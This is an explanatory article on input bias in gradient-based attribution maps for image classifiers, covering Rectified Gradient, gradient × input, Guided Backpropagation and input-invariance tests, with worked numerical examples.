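# Input bias in gradient-based attribution: Rectified Gradients and the attempts to correct it

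## What is a gradient attribution map, and how can the input bias it?

An attribution map is an array of scores, one for each input feature, meant to show how much each feature matters to a neural network's output. For an image classifier the features are pixels, and the map usually appears as a heatmap of the same size as the image. Gradient-based attribution methods compute these scores by working backwards from the network's output to its input, using derivatives or rules adapted from them. Input bias is a fault in some of the resulting maps, in which the scores partly reflect the image's pixel values, such as its brightness, rather than what the network does with those pixels. Brocki and Chung (2020) described the fault under this name in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*. They had noticed that one method, Rectified Gradient (RectGrad), left dark objects out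 of its maps even when the network depended on them.

### The class score and the plain gradient

An image classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel: its red, green and blue intensities. The network computes a score for each class it knows and picks the class with the highest score. A final step, the softmax, usually converts the scores into probabilities, but attribution methods mostly use the scores themselves. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives a reason for this in its search for images that best represent a class: the probability of "dog" can rise without any change in the "dog" score, simply because the scores of the other classes fall.

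S(x) is the score of the class under study, where x is the image and xᵢ is one of its numbers. The plain gradient consists of the derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ for every i. Each derivative measures how fast the score changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other numbers stay fixed. If the derivative is 2, raising xᵢ by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02, and if it is −2, the score drops by about 0.02. This estimate may fail for larger changes because a deep network is not a linear function of its input.

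Simonyan and colleagues justified the plain gradient by starting from a linear model of the score, S(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight in w measures how much the corresponding pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but its first-order Taylor expansion around a given image is a linear approximation whose weights are the plain gradient. Pixels with a large gradient need to change least to affect the score most, and Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object. For colour images they kept only the largest of the three derivatives at each pixel, ignoring sign, and called the result a saliency map.

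They loosely tested this expectation in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a contest on a large collection of labelled photographs. Their network was trained on 1.2 million images with class labels but no object locations. They used the gradient map to seed a program that separates foreground from background by colour, then drew a box around the foreground. The boxes had a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry, which was trained with location data. So the plain gradient carries some information about where an object is, although the colour program also helped to locate it.

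### How a gradient passes through a ReLU

The gradient passes backward from the score to the pixels through every layer of the network. A typical unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, z. In most of the networks discussed here, that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(z, 0), so it keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the unit's activation, and a unit is active when its activation is above zero.

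Backpropagation computes the gradient with the chain rule. Along any path from a pixel to the score, it multiplies the derivatives of the successive steps, and then it adds up the products over all paths. Crossing a weighted sum means multiplying by a weight. Crossing a ReLU is even simpler, because the function has slope 1 when the unit is active and slope 0 when it is not:

gradient below the ReLU = gradient above the ReLU × 1(a > 0)

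Here a is the activation, and 1(a > 0) equals 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example with four units, whose pre-activations (values of z) are 1, 0, −1 and −10. The gradients arriving from above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1, and only the 0.4 passes through. The sign of the arriving gradient doesn't matter, so a gradient of −0.5 would also pass if it reached an active unit.

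The image affects which units are active, so the plain gradient depends on the image too. This dependence alone is not input bias, because the image affects the units only through the network's learned weights, and a network with different weights would have different active units.

### Why researchers multiplied the gradient by the input

Plain gradient maps are often disappointing to look at. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) showed one for a photograph of a gazelle, computed on the image classifier Inception v3. The bright pixels were scattered over the picture and at best roughly matched the regions a person would pick out. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports a similar case on GoogLeNet, where most of the high-gradient pixels for a photograph of a camera fell outside the camera. Blacking out parts of the image to the left of the camera and above it did not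 change this.

Smilkov and colleagues left open the possibility that the scatter accurately shows what the network does. They also suggested that the derivative may vary sharply between images that look identical to a human. Another possible cause is saturation, where a feature has already had its full effect on the score, so a small further change has no effect.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates saturation with a small network. It has two inputs, p and q, one ReLU unit with output h = max(0, 1 − p − q), and a final output y = 1 − h. When both inputs are 0, h is 1 and y is 0. When both are 1, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so h is 0 and y is 1. The inputs changed the output, but their plain gradients are both zero at this second point because the ReLU is inactive.

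A cheap remedy for poor-looking maps was already in circulation. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, multiplied the plain gradient, feature by feature, by the input value:

gradient × input = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

The product of a feature's gradient and its value is a first-order estimate of how much the score would fall if that feature were set to zero. The paper tested this product on a network with the VGG16 architecture, trained on small photographs (64 by 64 pixels) from 200 classes, and reported that the maps improved substantially. Its evidence was a row of pictures comparing the absolute value of the gradient with the positive part of the product, so both the multiplication and the treatment of negative scores differed between the maps.

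Later papers also described gradient × input as a way to ease saturation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that it can address the problem, and Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) listed it among the remedies in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, the paper that introduced RectGrad. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) were more cautious. They preferred the product to the plain gradient because it takes the sign and strength of the input into account, but added that saturation remains. In the small network above, for example, the gradient is 0 at p = q = 1, so multiplying it by the input still gives 0. Multiplication can at most help where the gradient has shrunk but is not zero and the input value is large.

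The main remaining attraction of multiplying the gradient by the input is a sharper map, but Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that the sharpness may come from the photograph. Where the image has an edge between black and white, the product can have an edge too, even if the gradient has none. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) also found it unclear how much of the added sharpness comes from the original image.

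### Input bias

Input bias is the part of an attribution map that comes from the input values themselves rather than from what the trained model computes with them. It can add structure to a map, as with the borrowed edge, or remove it, as with the dark objects missing from RectGrad's maps.

*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) gives a rough sense of the size of this bias, using MNIST, a set of small images of white handwritten digits on black. When a network's weights are random, its gradients are effectively noise, so a map that multiplies them by the input is the image times noise. The paper compared pairs of such maps for the same image, leaving out the black pixels and ignoring the signs of the scores. Their rank correlation averaged 0.424, where 0 means no relation. Since neither map reflected any knowledge of digits, the correlation came from the image they both contained.

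In the same study, the correlation between scores from a trained network and a randomised one dropped to zero when their signs were kept. The input therefore contributes to the size of the scores, while the network determines their signs. A heatmap that displays only absolute values discards the signs, which are the part the network controls most directly.

"Bias" has two other meanings in this literature besides input bias. One is the constant that each unit adds to its weighted sum, the b in w·x + b. These constants can also receive attribution. In an example from the 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, a ReLU unit has a single input and a constant of −10. When the input is just above 10, the output is barely above zero, yet gradient × input assigns slightly more than 10 to the input and −10 to the constant. Some methods deliberately include the constants in the map. *Full-Gradient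 Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) displays what it calls bias-gradients, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, puts methods of this type in their own category.

The other meaning of "bias" is social. Wang and colleagues mention the news organisation ProPublica's report on COMPAS, a system used in criminal justice that predicted a higher likelihood of reoffending for African-American defendants. Input bias is a fault in the explanation rather than in the model's predictions, so it can affect the map of a model whose predictions are accurate and fair.

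Input bias can enter a map in two ways. The more obvious is input multiplication, where a method multiplies its backpropagated scores by the input as a final step. Gradient × input does this by definition. Ancona and colleagues showed that three other well-known methods, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and one version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, also multiply a quantity that depends on the model by either the input or the difference between the input and a baseline. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of a feature, often a black image. A pixel that equals the baseline gets a score of zero, regardless of how the network uses that pixel.

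The less obvious route is a backward rule that tends to redraw the image, even without any multiplication by the input. Methods that use modified backpropagation replace the chain rule with another rule for passing scores back through the network. Guided Backpropagation, for instance, blocks the gradient at inactive ReLU units, as the chain rule does, but also blocks it wherever the gradient itself is negative. Its maps are much cleaner than the plain gradient's. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) compared the two methods on a trained VGG-16 network, using a photograph of a tabby cat and computing maps for the highest-scoring class and for randomly chosen classes. The plain gradient changed greatly from class to class, while the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed. The paper concluded that Guided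 Backpropagation partially recovers the image and does not show what the network's decision rests on.

RectGrad changes the backward rule at the ReLU and multiplies by the input at the end, and both steps could introduce input bias. Kim and colleagues argue, however, that its particular backward rule avoids the image-recovery problem.

### Why a biased map misleads

When input bias removes an object from the map, the viewer concludes that the model ignored the object. Brocki and Chung give the example of RectGrad maps for the concept "eyeglasses" in a model of human faces. For people in sunglasses, the maps highlighted the skin around the lenses and left the lenses dark.

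The opposite error is harder to catch because the map looks right. Adebayo and colleagues compared several methods' maps for Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a classifier. Some of the maps strikingly resembled the edge detector's output. That output even marked features that seem relevant to the predicted class, since objects have edges. A person who sees the outline of a bird and knows that the network predicted "bird" will readily mistake the outline for the reason for the prediction.

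Classifiers sometimes rely on something other than the object they are meant to recognize. Wang and colleagues cite a model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An attribution map that traced the animal would have wrongly suggested that the model relied on the animal itself.

There is no known correct map to compare an attribution map against. In an example from *Saliency Maps*, a VGG-16 network classifies a photograph of a dog with a book as "greyhound", with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient highlights the dog and some areas around the book. The map may be wrong about those areas, or the network may have used them, and a reader cannot tell which from the picture alone.

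## How does Rectified Gradient work?

Plain gradient maps are noisy, meaning that they give high scores to scattered parts of the image that look irrelevant, mostly in the background. In 2019, Kim and colleagues argued that researchers had built a family of attribution methods on explanations of this noise that nobody had rigorously tested. They ran experiments to find the cause and designed RectGrad to remove the noise.

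### Three explanations of the noise

The simplest explanation for the noise, and one that Smilkov and colleagues had left open, is that the network really does depend on the scattered pixels. There was already some evidence against this. In the camera photograph from *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, blacking out part of the highlighted background slightly raised GoogLeNet's probability for "reflex camera", from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the network evidently did not need those pixels, at least in that photograph.

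Another explanation is that the gradient is discontinuous. The score of a ReLU network is made up of linear pieces, so its gradient can jump wherever a unit switches on or off. Smilkov and colleagues moved a photograph in small steps towards a copy with very faint random noise. The two ends of the path looked identical to a human, and the network classified every image along it correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. They proposed averaging out these fluctuations with a method called SmoothGrad, which adds fresh random noise to the image n times and averages the resulting gradient maps:

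SmoothGrad map = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇S(x + noiseₖ)

On Inception v3, the averaged maps looked cleaner, but averaging more than about 50 copies made little further difference. This doesn't prove that discontinuity caused the noise, and Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that averaging might sharpen the maps for some other reason.

The remaining explanation is saturation, which leaves important features with small gradients. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* looked for saturation in GoogLeNet by gradually brightening thirty random photographs from black to their normal intensity. The score of the top class levelled off for every image, and for most of them at around 20% of normal intensity. Saturation therefore seems common. It explains why a map might miss important pixels, but it does not directly explain why background pixels have large gradients.

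### Irrelevant features that pass through ReLUs

A background pixel can have a nonzero gradient only if active units connect it to the score through every layer, so Kim and colleagues began by looking for such units in a small convolutional network. This kind of network slides learned filters across the image and records each filter's activations in a grid called a feature map. Theirs classified CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with 74.6% test accuracy. The researchers had expected its filters to remove most of the background, but they found many background activations in every convolutional layer, and these active units let the gradient through.

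To test whether the network still used those background activations, Kim and colleagues took 100 correctly classified images, ten from each class, and marked the object in each. They then blanked out background activations inside the network, a few more at a time, in random order. At each stage they recorded the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other nine. This margin, averaged over 50 random orders and all 100 images, stayed positive throughout, so they concluded that background activations are generally irrelevant to the classification.

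This experiment shows that the object features are usually enough for the network to pick the right class. It is weaker evidence that the background has no effect on the score, because a margin can shrink a lot and still be positive. An average can also hide images whose class changed, and Kim and colleagues claim only that most images kept the same class.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues pasted the same patch of random pixels into the upper left corner of every training image and trained a new network. Its accuracy was 73.1%, close to the original. A patch that appears in every image can't help to tell the classes apart, but the plain gradient on it was still nonzero. They took this as further evidence that irrelevant features contaminate the gradient. But the gradient could be a correct measure of sensitivity even though the patch was useless for classification. It measures how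 the output would change if the patch changed, and because the patch was always the same during training, nothing pushed the network to become insensitive to such changes.

Based on these experiments, Kim and colleagues rejected the idea that the noise faithfully reflects how the network makes its decisions. They reinterpreted its meaningless local fluctuations as a side effect of irrelevant features passing through ReLUs, whose threshold of zero is too low to stop them. They did not test the saturation explanation, and they left open why networks don't learn to filter out the background.

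*Saliency strikes back* (2023) later traced much of the fine-grained noise to another cause, max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. The gradient returns only to the unit that supplied the maximum, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Average-pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly, produced less of this noise. Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had two max-pooling layers, so both causes may have contributed to its noise.

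*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) shows that a checkerboard can arise even without a ReLU or a pooling layer. In its example, a filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 covers a 2-by-2 block of pixels and moves two pixels at a time, so each pixel is multiplied by only one weight. The gradient of the summed output is 1 for three pixels in every block and −1 for the fourth, whatever the image.

The noise may also partly reflect what the network computes. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, write that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, and that some existing methods make their explanations less faithful by smoothing them. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a growing body of work in which a map's quality depends partly on how the network was trained. Irrelevant features passing through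 ReLUs are probably one of several sources of noise. By suppressing noise, RectGrad may also suppress something the network uses.

### The RectGrad rule

RectGrad replaces the zero threshold at each ReLU with a stricter one. Let aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ be the activation of unit i in layer l, and let Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ be the gradient that reaches it from above. Where the chain rule passes this gradient on whenever aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is above zero, RectGrad passes it on only if the product of activation and gradient exceeds a threshold τ:

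Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = 1(aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ · Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ > τ) · Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾

Kim and colleagues call this product the unit's importance score. It is the same calculation as gradient × input, but for a unit inside the network. The score only determines whether the gradient passes, and a gradient that passes is unchanged.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and store every activation.
2. Send the gradient of the class score backwards.
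3. At each ReLU layer, compute the importance scores, set τ to their q-th percentile, and replace the gradient with zero at every unit that does not exceed τ.
4. Use ordinary backpropagation through weighted sums and pooling layers.
5. At the input, multiply the gradient by the pixel values and replace negative results with zero.

The final score of pixel value xᵢ is therefore

xᵢ · Rᵢ⁽¹⁾ · 1(xᵢ · Rᵢ⁽¹⁾ > 0)

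which is always zero when xᵢ is zero, the source of the missing dark objects that Brocki and Chung noticed.

The user chooses q, and τ then varies from layer to layer. With q = 98, for example, only about the top 2% of units in each layer pass their gradient on. A single fixed τ might exceed every score in some layer, and then no gradient would pass through that layer. The code that accompanies the paper computes the percentile over all the units of a layer for one image, so it ranks units from different filters and positions together.

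RectGrad thresholds the gradient at every layer, before noise can build up. Kim and colleagues argue that deleting low values from the plain gradient at the end would be too late, based on maps they drew at successive layers of Inception V4, a larger ImageNet classifier. Irrelevant features had fairly small gradients in the upper layers, but backpropagation multiplies gradients repeatedly, and the noise grew. By the time it reached the pixels, it could no longer be separated from the useful part by size.

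### Choosing the importance score

Kim and colleagues considered four rules for deciding which units should pass the gradient. The rules compare the threshold with the product a · R, the absolute value of that product, the activation a alone, or the gradient R alone. They illustrated the difference with a single-layer model:

f = a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ + b

The activations (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) are (3, 2, 1, 0), and b is a constant. The gradient for each unit is simply its weight. With q = 74, only the unit with the highest score passes, and each rule selects a different one:

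| Unit | Activation a | Gradient R | Product a · R | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 3 | 1 | 3 | Activation alone |
| a₂ | 2 | 10 | 20 | Product (RectGrad) |
| a₃ | 1 | −100 | −100 | Absolute value of the product |
| a₄ | 0 | 1000 | 0 | Gradient alone |

The activation rule selects a₁, which is the most active unit but adds only 3 to the output. The gradient rule selects a₄, which has a huge weight but is inactive and contributes nothing. The choice between the other two rules depends on what "important" means. The unit a₃ has by far the largest effect, but it lowers the output by 100. A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so Kim and colleagues wanted the units that add the most to that score. The signed product meets this goal by selecting a₂.

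They extended the argument to deeper networks one layer at a time. Suppose the rule has found an influential unit in some layer, and the class score depends approximately linearly on that unit, with slope R. If the unit computes the weighted sum in the example, each unit below it contributes approximately its activation times its weight times R. This product is its importance score, so the same rule can select units in the layer below.

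Kim and colleagues also tried a mixed version, with the signed product at the final layer and its absolute value everywhere else. In their sample images, this version often missed the object's distinctive features or highlighted the background. They chose the rule largely on the basis of this visual comparison.

In deeper networks, the signed product can make RectGrad miss inputs that raise the score by suppressing a unit that lowers it. This happens in the small saturation network described earlier, with output y = 1 − h. When both inputs are 0.2, the hidden unit h is 0.6 and y is 0.4. Raising either input slightly would raise y by the same amount, so the plain gradient is 1 for both. But the gradient that reaches h from above is −1, so h's importance score is −0.6, and any threshold of zero or more blocks the gradient there. RectGrad then gives both inputs a score of zero, although they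 are the only reason y is above zero. Shrikumar and colleagues had made the same criticism of two older methods, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, which also discard negative gradients.

### Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation

Deconvolution comes from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to see which pattern in an image had excited a particular unit inside a network. Their method keeps that unit's activation, sets the others in its layer to zero, and works back to the pixels by repeating three operations:

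- **Unpooling** puts each value back where the maximum was, using positions, called switches, that the network stored during max-pooling.
- **Rectification** replaces negative values with zero, because the activations it is trying to reconstruct can't be negative.
- **Filtering** applies the layer's own filters in reverse.

The reverse filtering is the same as ordinary backpropagation through a convolution. The difference lies at the ReLU, where Deconvolution checks the sign of the value that arrives from above and ignores whether the unit was active:

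Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = 1(Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ > 0) · Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾

Guided Backpropagation followed in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), a paper about convolutional networks without max-pooling. Such networks have no switches, and Deconvolution failed to produce recognisable images from their higher layers. The paper's solution was to combine Deconvolution's condition with the chain rule's. With zᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ as the unit's value before the ReLU, the rule is

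Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = 1(zᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ > 0) · 1(Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ > 0) · Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾

The activation pattern supplies the information about the image that would otherwise come from the switches. *Striving for Simplicity* makes clear that the result is no longer a true gradient.

When τ = 0, RectGrad gives exactly the same map as Guided Backpropagation × input with negative values removed. The proof is short. RectGrad passes a gradient at τ = 0 if aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ · Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ > 0. A product is positive only if both factors are positive or both are negative. A ReLU never outputs a negative value, so both must be positive, and aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is positive exactly when zᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is. Hence

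1(aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ · Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ > 0) = 1(zᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ > 0) · 1(Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ > 0)

and the two rules agree at every ReLU. Both methods start from the same class score and use ordinary backpropagation everywhere else, so they deliver the same values Rᵢ⁽¹⁾ to the input. RectGrad then multiplies these values by the pixels and removes the negative results, which completes the proof.

Deconvolution fits into the same scheme with a small change. Adding a tiny positive number ε to every activation makes aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + ε always positive, so the sign of the product depends only on the gradient. With this altered score and τ = 0, RectGrad is Deconvolution × input with negative values removed.

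RectGrad's similarity to Guided Backpropagation is a potential problem, because Nie and colleagues had shown that Guided Backpropagation partially recovers the image. Kim and colleagues reply that this analysis does not cover RectGrad's importance scores or layer-by-layer thresholds, and report that RectGrad's maps are sensitive to the class.

### What the threshold does to the map

Kim and colleagues varied q on three ImageNet photographs of cabbage butterflies, using Inception V4. At q = 0 the attribution maps were incomprehensible. They improved greatly by q = 20, hardly changed up to q = 80, and then became sparser.

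At q = 0, τ is the lowest importance score in the layer, which is usually negative. An inactive unit's score of zero then exceeds τ, so RectGrad lets through gradients that even the chain rule would block. The poor maps at q = 0 therefore differ from the Guided Backpropagation maps just described, which require τ = 0.

Kim and colleagues suspect that inactive units cause the long plateau. Most units in a ReLU network have zero activation and therefore zero importance, so τ stays near zero over a wide range of percentiles. When τ is near zero, RectGrad is practically the same as Guided Backpropagation × input. Kim and colleagues say that q must exceed 80 for the maps to highlight important regions "instead of reconstruct input images".

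With q between 80 and 90, the maps showed the butterfly along with nearby flowers or grass, which may have helped the network identify it. Above 95, they narrowed to the spots on the butterfly's wings. Kim and colleagues used q = 98 for their visual comparisons with other methods.

No independent standard exists for choosing q, so the user decides how much of the image to show. The flowers disappear from the map as q rises, even though the network and its prediction stay the same. A blank area at q = 98 may contain features that the network used but whose importance scores fell just below the threshold.

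### Two optional adjustments

Kim and colleagues added two techniques to improve the look of the maps. One of them, the padding trick, deals with false highlights along the border. Convolutional layers usually surround their input with zeros so that the output keeps the same size. If zero is an unusual value for that layer, the units along the edge can become highly active, which raises their importance scores and makes the gradient flow through the border instead of the relevant features. The trick sets the outermost ring of the gradient to zero before the gradient passes back through each padded convolution. This could weaken the scores of real features near the edge, but Kim and colleagues did not find it a significant problem in practice.

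The proportional redistribution rule smooths the rough maps that an all-or-nothing threshold tends to produce. It changes the backward pass through max-pooling, where ordinary backpropagation gives the whole gradient to the most active unit. The new rule divides the gradient among the units in proportion to their activations:

gradient for unit j = R · aⱼ / Σₖ aₖ

If four pooled units have activations of 3, 1, 0 and 0 and the arriving gradient is 0.8, ordinary backpropagation gives them 0.8, 0, 0 and 0. Proportional redistribution gives them 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0.

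*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) derived the rule for a layer that adds activations, where it divides the output into shares, called relevance, that add up to the whole. Kim and colleagues apply it to a gradient and to a layer that takes a maximum, so the shares no longer have to add up. In the example, activation times gradient totals 2.4 under ordinary backpropagation (3 × 0.8) but 2.0 after redistribution (3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2). The adjustment makes the map smoother, but the original derivation is not evidence that it makes the map more accurate.

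## Why does multiplying by the input hide black or grey pixels?

RectGrad's last step multiplies by the input, so any pixel stored as zero gets a score of zero, however large its gradient. Gradient × input has the same problem, so RectGrad's thresholds aren't the cause. A model with no hidden layers is enough to show how the problem arises.

### A score of zero for a black pixel

Take a greyscale image of four pixels, where 0 stands for black and 1 for white. The pixels are black (0), dark grey (0.2), mid-grey (0.5) and near-white (0.9), and the class score is

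S(x) = −4x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + x₄

The gradient of a linear score is the list of its weights. Here the weights are (−4, 2, 3, 1) and the pixel values are (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9), where 0 is black. The score is most sensitive to the black pixel. Brightening that pixel by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.4, while brightening the near-white pixel by the same amount raises it by only 0.1. But multiplying the gradient by the input gives (0, 0.4, 1.5, 0.9), which ranks the black pixel last because its product is 0 whatever its weight.

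Nearly black pixels also fade. A pixel with a value of 0.02 needs a gradient 45 times as large as the near-white pixel's to get the same score. In a colour image, the multiplication applies separately to red, green and blue, and Kim and colleagues added the three results to get one score per pixel. A pure red pixel has the values 1, 0 and 0, so its score reflects only the gradient for red, even if a little more green would change the prediction.

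Smilkov and colleagues pointed out the problem in 2017, three years before Brocki and Chung named it. They gave the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is zero, a map that includes the multiplication can never highlight the ball. They also saw a reason to multiply: in a linear model, multiplying a feature's value by its gradient gives what the feature adds to the score. RectGrad, published two years later, kept the multiplication.

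### Moving the zero from black to grey

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most classifiers rescale these numbers. Common ranges are 0 to 1, −0.5 to 0.5, and −1 to 1. In the last two, zero is mid-grey.

To see what this does to the map, subtract 0.5 from each of the four pixels. The score of every image stays the same if the model also gains a constant of 0.5 × (−4 + 2 + 3 + 1) = 1:

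S(x′) = −4x′₁ + 2x′₂ + 3x′₃ + x′₄ + 1

For the example image, both versions give a score of 2.8. The weights haven't changed, so the gradient hasn't either, but the products have:

| Pixel | Gradient | Value if black is 0 | Product | Value if mid-grey is 0 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −4 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Dark grey | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Mid-grey | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
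| Near-white | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The black pixel now has the highest score, and the mid-grey pixel's score, which was the highest before, has dropped to zero. Only the numbers that represent the colours have changed, and the model still gives the same answer for every picture.

Subtracting c from every pixel changes each product by −c times that pixel's gradient. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* proves that in a ReLU network without constants, the products of gradient and input add up to the score. In the original example, they total 2.8, which equals the score. After the shift they total 1.8, because the other 1 has moved into the constant, which the map does not show.

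Rescaling the pixel values has no such effect. If all pixel values double, the model needs weights half as large to compute the same score, so the products stay the same. The ranges −0.5 to 0.5 and −1 to 1 therefore give identical gradient × input maps for the same function.

Kim and colleagues scaled the pixel values of their CIFAR-10 images to between −1 and 1, so multiplication hid mid-grey rather than black in those maps. Brocki and Chung pointed out that rescaling only moves the bias to another colour, and illustrated this with photographs of grey owls. When pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, none is exactly mid-grey, which would be 127.5. The nearest values, 127 and 128, become about −0.002 and 0.002 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, so multiplication reduces their scores to about 0.2% of the gradient, too little to notice on a heatmap.

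In the shifted example, RectGrad also deletes the dark grey pixel because its product is negative, leaving (2, 0, 0, 0.4). Brightening this pixel would still raise the score, so its gradient is positive, but its value is negative because it is darker than the new zero. With pixel values from 0 to 1, RectGrad deletes only pixels with a negative gradient. Moving zero to mid-grey makes it also delete dark pixels with a positive gradient and keep dark pixels with a negative one.

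Kim and colleagues skipped the step that deletes all negative scores when they drew the maps for their experiments, to show that this step was not what made RectGrad's maps look better. Those maps could still hide pixels with colour values close to zero.

### Zero in a hidden layer and zero in an image

RectGrad's importance scores inside the network are also products of activation and gradient, but multiplying by the activation is easier to defend there. A ReLU unit with an activation of zero contributes nothing to the next layer, whatever the weights above it, so it is reasonable for RectGrad to ignore that unit.

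If black is encoded as zero, a black pixel sends zero to the next layer, as an inactive ReLU unit does, and multiplying the gradient by either value gives zero. When a ReLU unit's weighted sum is well below zero, a small change to that sum leaves the activation and the class score unchanged. The chain rule already blocks the gradient at this unit, so multiplying by zero discards nothing that the plain gradient would have kept. A black pixel has no ReLU of its own to block the gradient, so its gradient can be nonzero, and multiplying by zero discards it. In the four-pixel example, a small change to the black pixel affects the score more than the same change to any other pixel.

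The two zeros also have different origins. The network's learned weights and constants determine which patterns leave a ReLU unit inactive, so a zero there means the unit has not detected its pattern. A pixel at zero is black or grey because a programmer assigned zero to that colour, and the programmer could choose another colour without changing any prediction.

Ancona and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in terms of baselines. Gradient × input has an implicit baseline of zero, so zero stands for a missing feature. But the baseline must be a possible input, and a feature that is present may also have that value, as the black ball's pixels do.

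They offer one possible justification for using zero. If a network has no constants and its activation functions are zero at zero, an all-zero image gives every class a score of zero, so the image is neutral. They report that the scores are often close to zero even when the network has constants, so the choice is reasonable but still arbitrary. By this standard, black is a better zero than mid-grey in the four-pixel example, because an all-black image scores 0 and an all-grey image scores 1. But even if an all-black image is neutral, a black pixel in another image can still be relevant.

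Multiplying activation by gradient can also miss important units in hidden layers. In the small saturation network described earlier, the output reaches 1 because the hidden unit has switched off, but a zero activation makes that unit's product zero. This problem is not merely a result of the chosen colour scale.

### Two networks that compute the same function

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested a shift like the one in the four-pixel example on a trained network. The network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and classified MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy. Its input pixels ranged from 0 for the black background up to 1 for the white strokes.

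They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. They did not retrain it. It had the same weights as the original, and only the constants in its first layer were different. If m is the shift and w is the list of weights for a first-layer unit, the new constant is

b₂ = b₁ − w·m

The weighted sum in that unit is then

w·(x + m) + b₁ − w·m = w·x + b₁

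which is the same as before. Everything above the first layer is therefore the same too, and the networks agree on every digit. Their plain gradients are also identical.

The gradient × input maps differed. In the original network, the multiplication gives the black background a score of zero. In the shifted network, it gives fully white strokes a score of zero and each background pixel the negative of its gradient. Someone comparing the two maps could conclude that one network relied on the strokes and the other on the background, although both compute the same function of the picture.

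Kindermans and colleagues proposed that attribution methods should satisfy input invariance, which means that transforming the input should change the map only if the model is sensitive to that transformation. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this test, and gradient × input failed. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline. It failed with a baseline of zero, which meant black for one network and white for the other, but passed when the baseline was the darkest value in the dataset, because that value shifted with the input and the difference stayed the same.

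Passing the test is weak evidence that a map is right. The two networks have the same weights and active units, so any method that uses only these gives the same map for both. Guided Backpropagation passes for this reason, even though Nie and colleagues found that it partially recovers the image.

Failure on a small MNIST network is stronger evidence than it might seem, because the argument is algebraic and does not depend on the network's size or training. But in a convolutional network that pads its input with zeros, the padding would have to shift along with the pixels, or the two networks would differ near the border.

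Gradient × input can be defended on the grounds that one map shows each pixel's effect relative to black and the other shows it relative to white. This is a fair reading, but viewers can't normally tell from a heatmap which colour is zero, and that colour may have been chosen only for convenience in training.

Kindermans and colleagues also showed that a shift can put an arbitrary picture into the map. They drew a cat and chose a different shift for each pixel. If g is the gradient for a particular digit image x, and s is the drawing that the map should show, the shift is

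m = s/g − x

Adding m to the image gives s/g, and multiplying this by g gives s. The first-layer constants again cancel the shift, so the predictions don't change. In the four-pixel example, a shift of (−0.25, 0.3, −0.17, 0.1) and a constant of −1.2 would give every pixel a score of about 1 and leave the total at 2.8.

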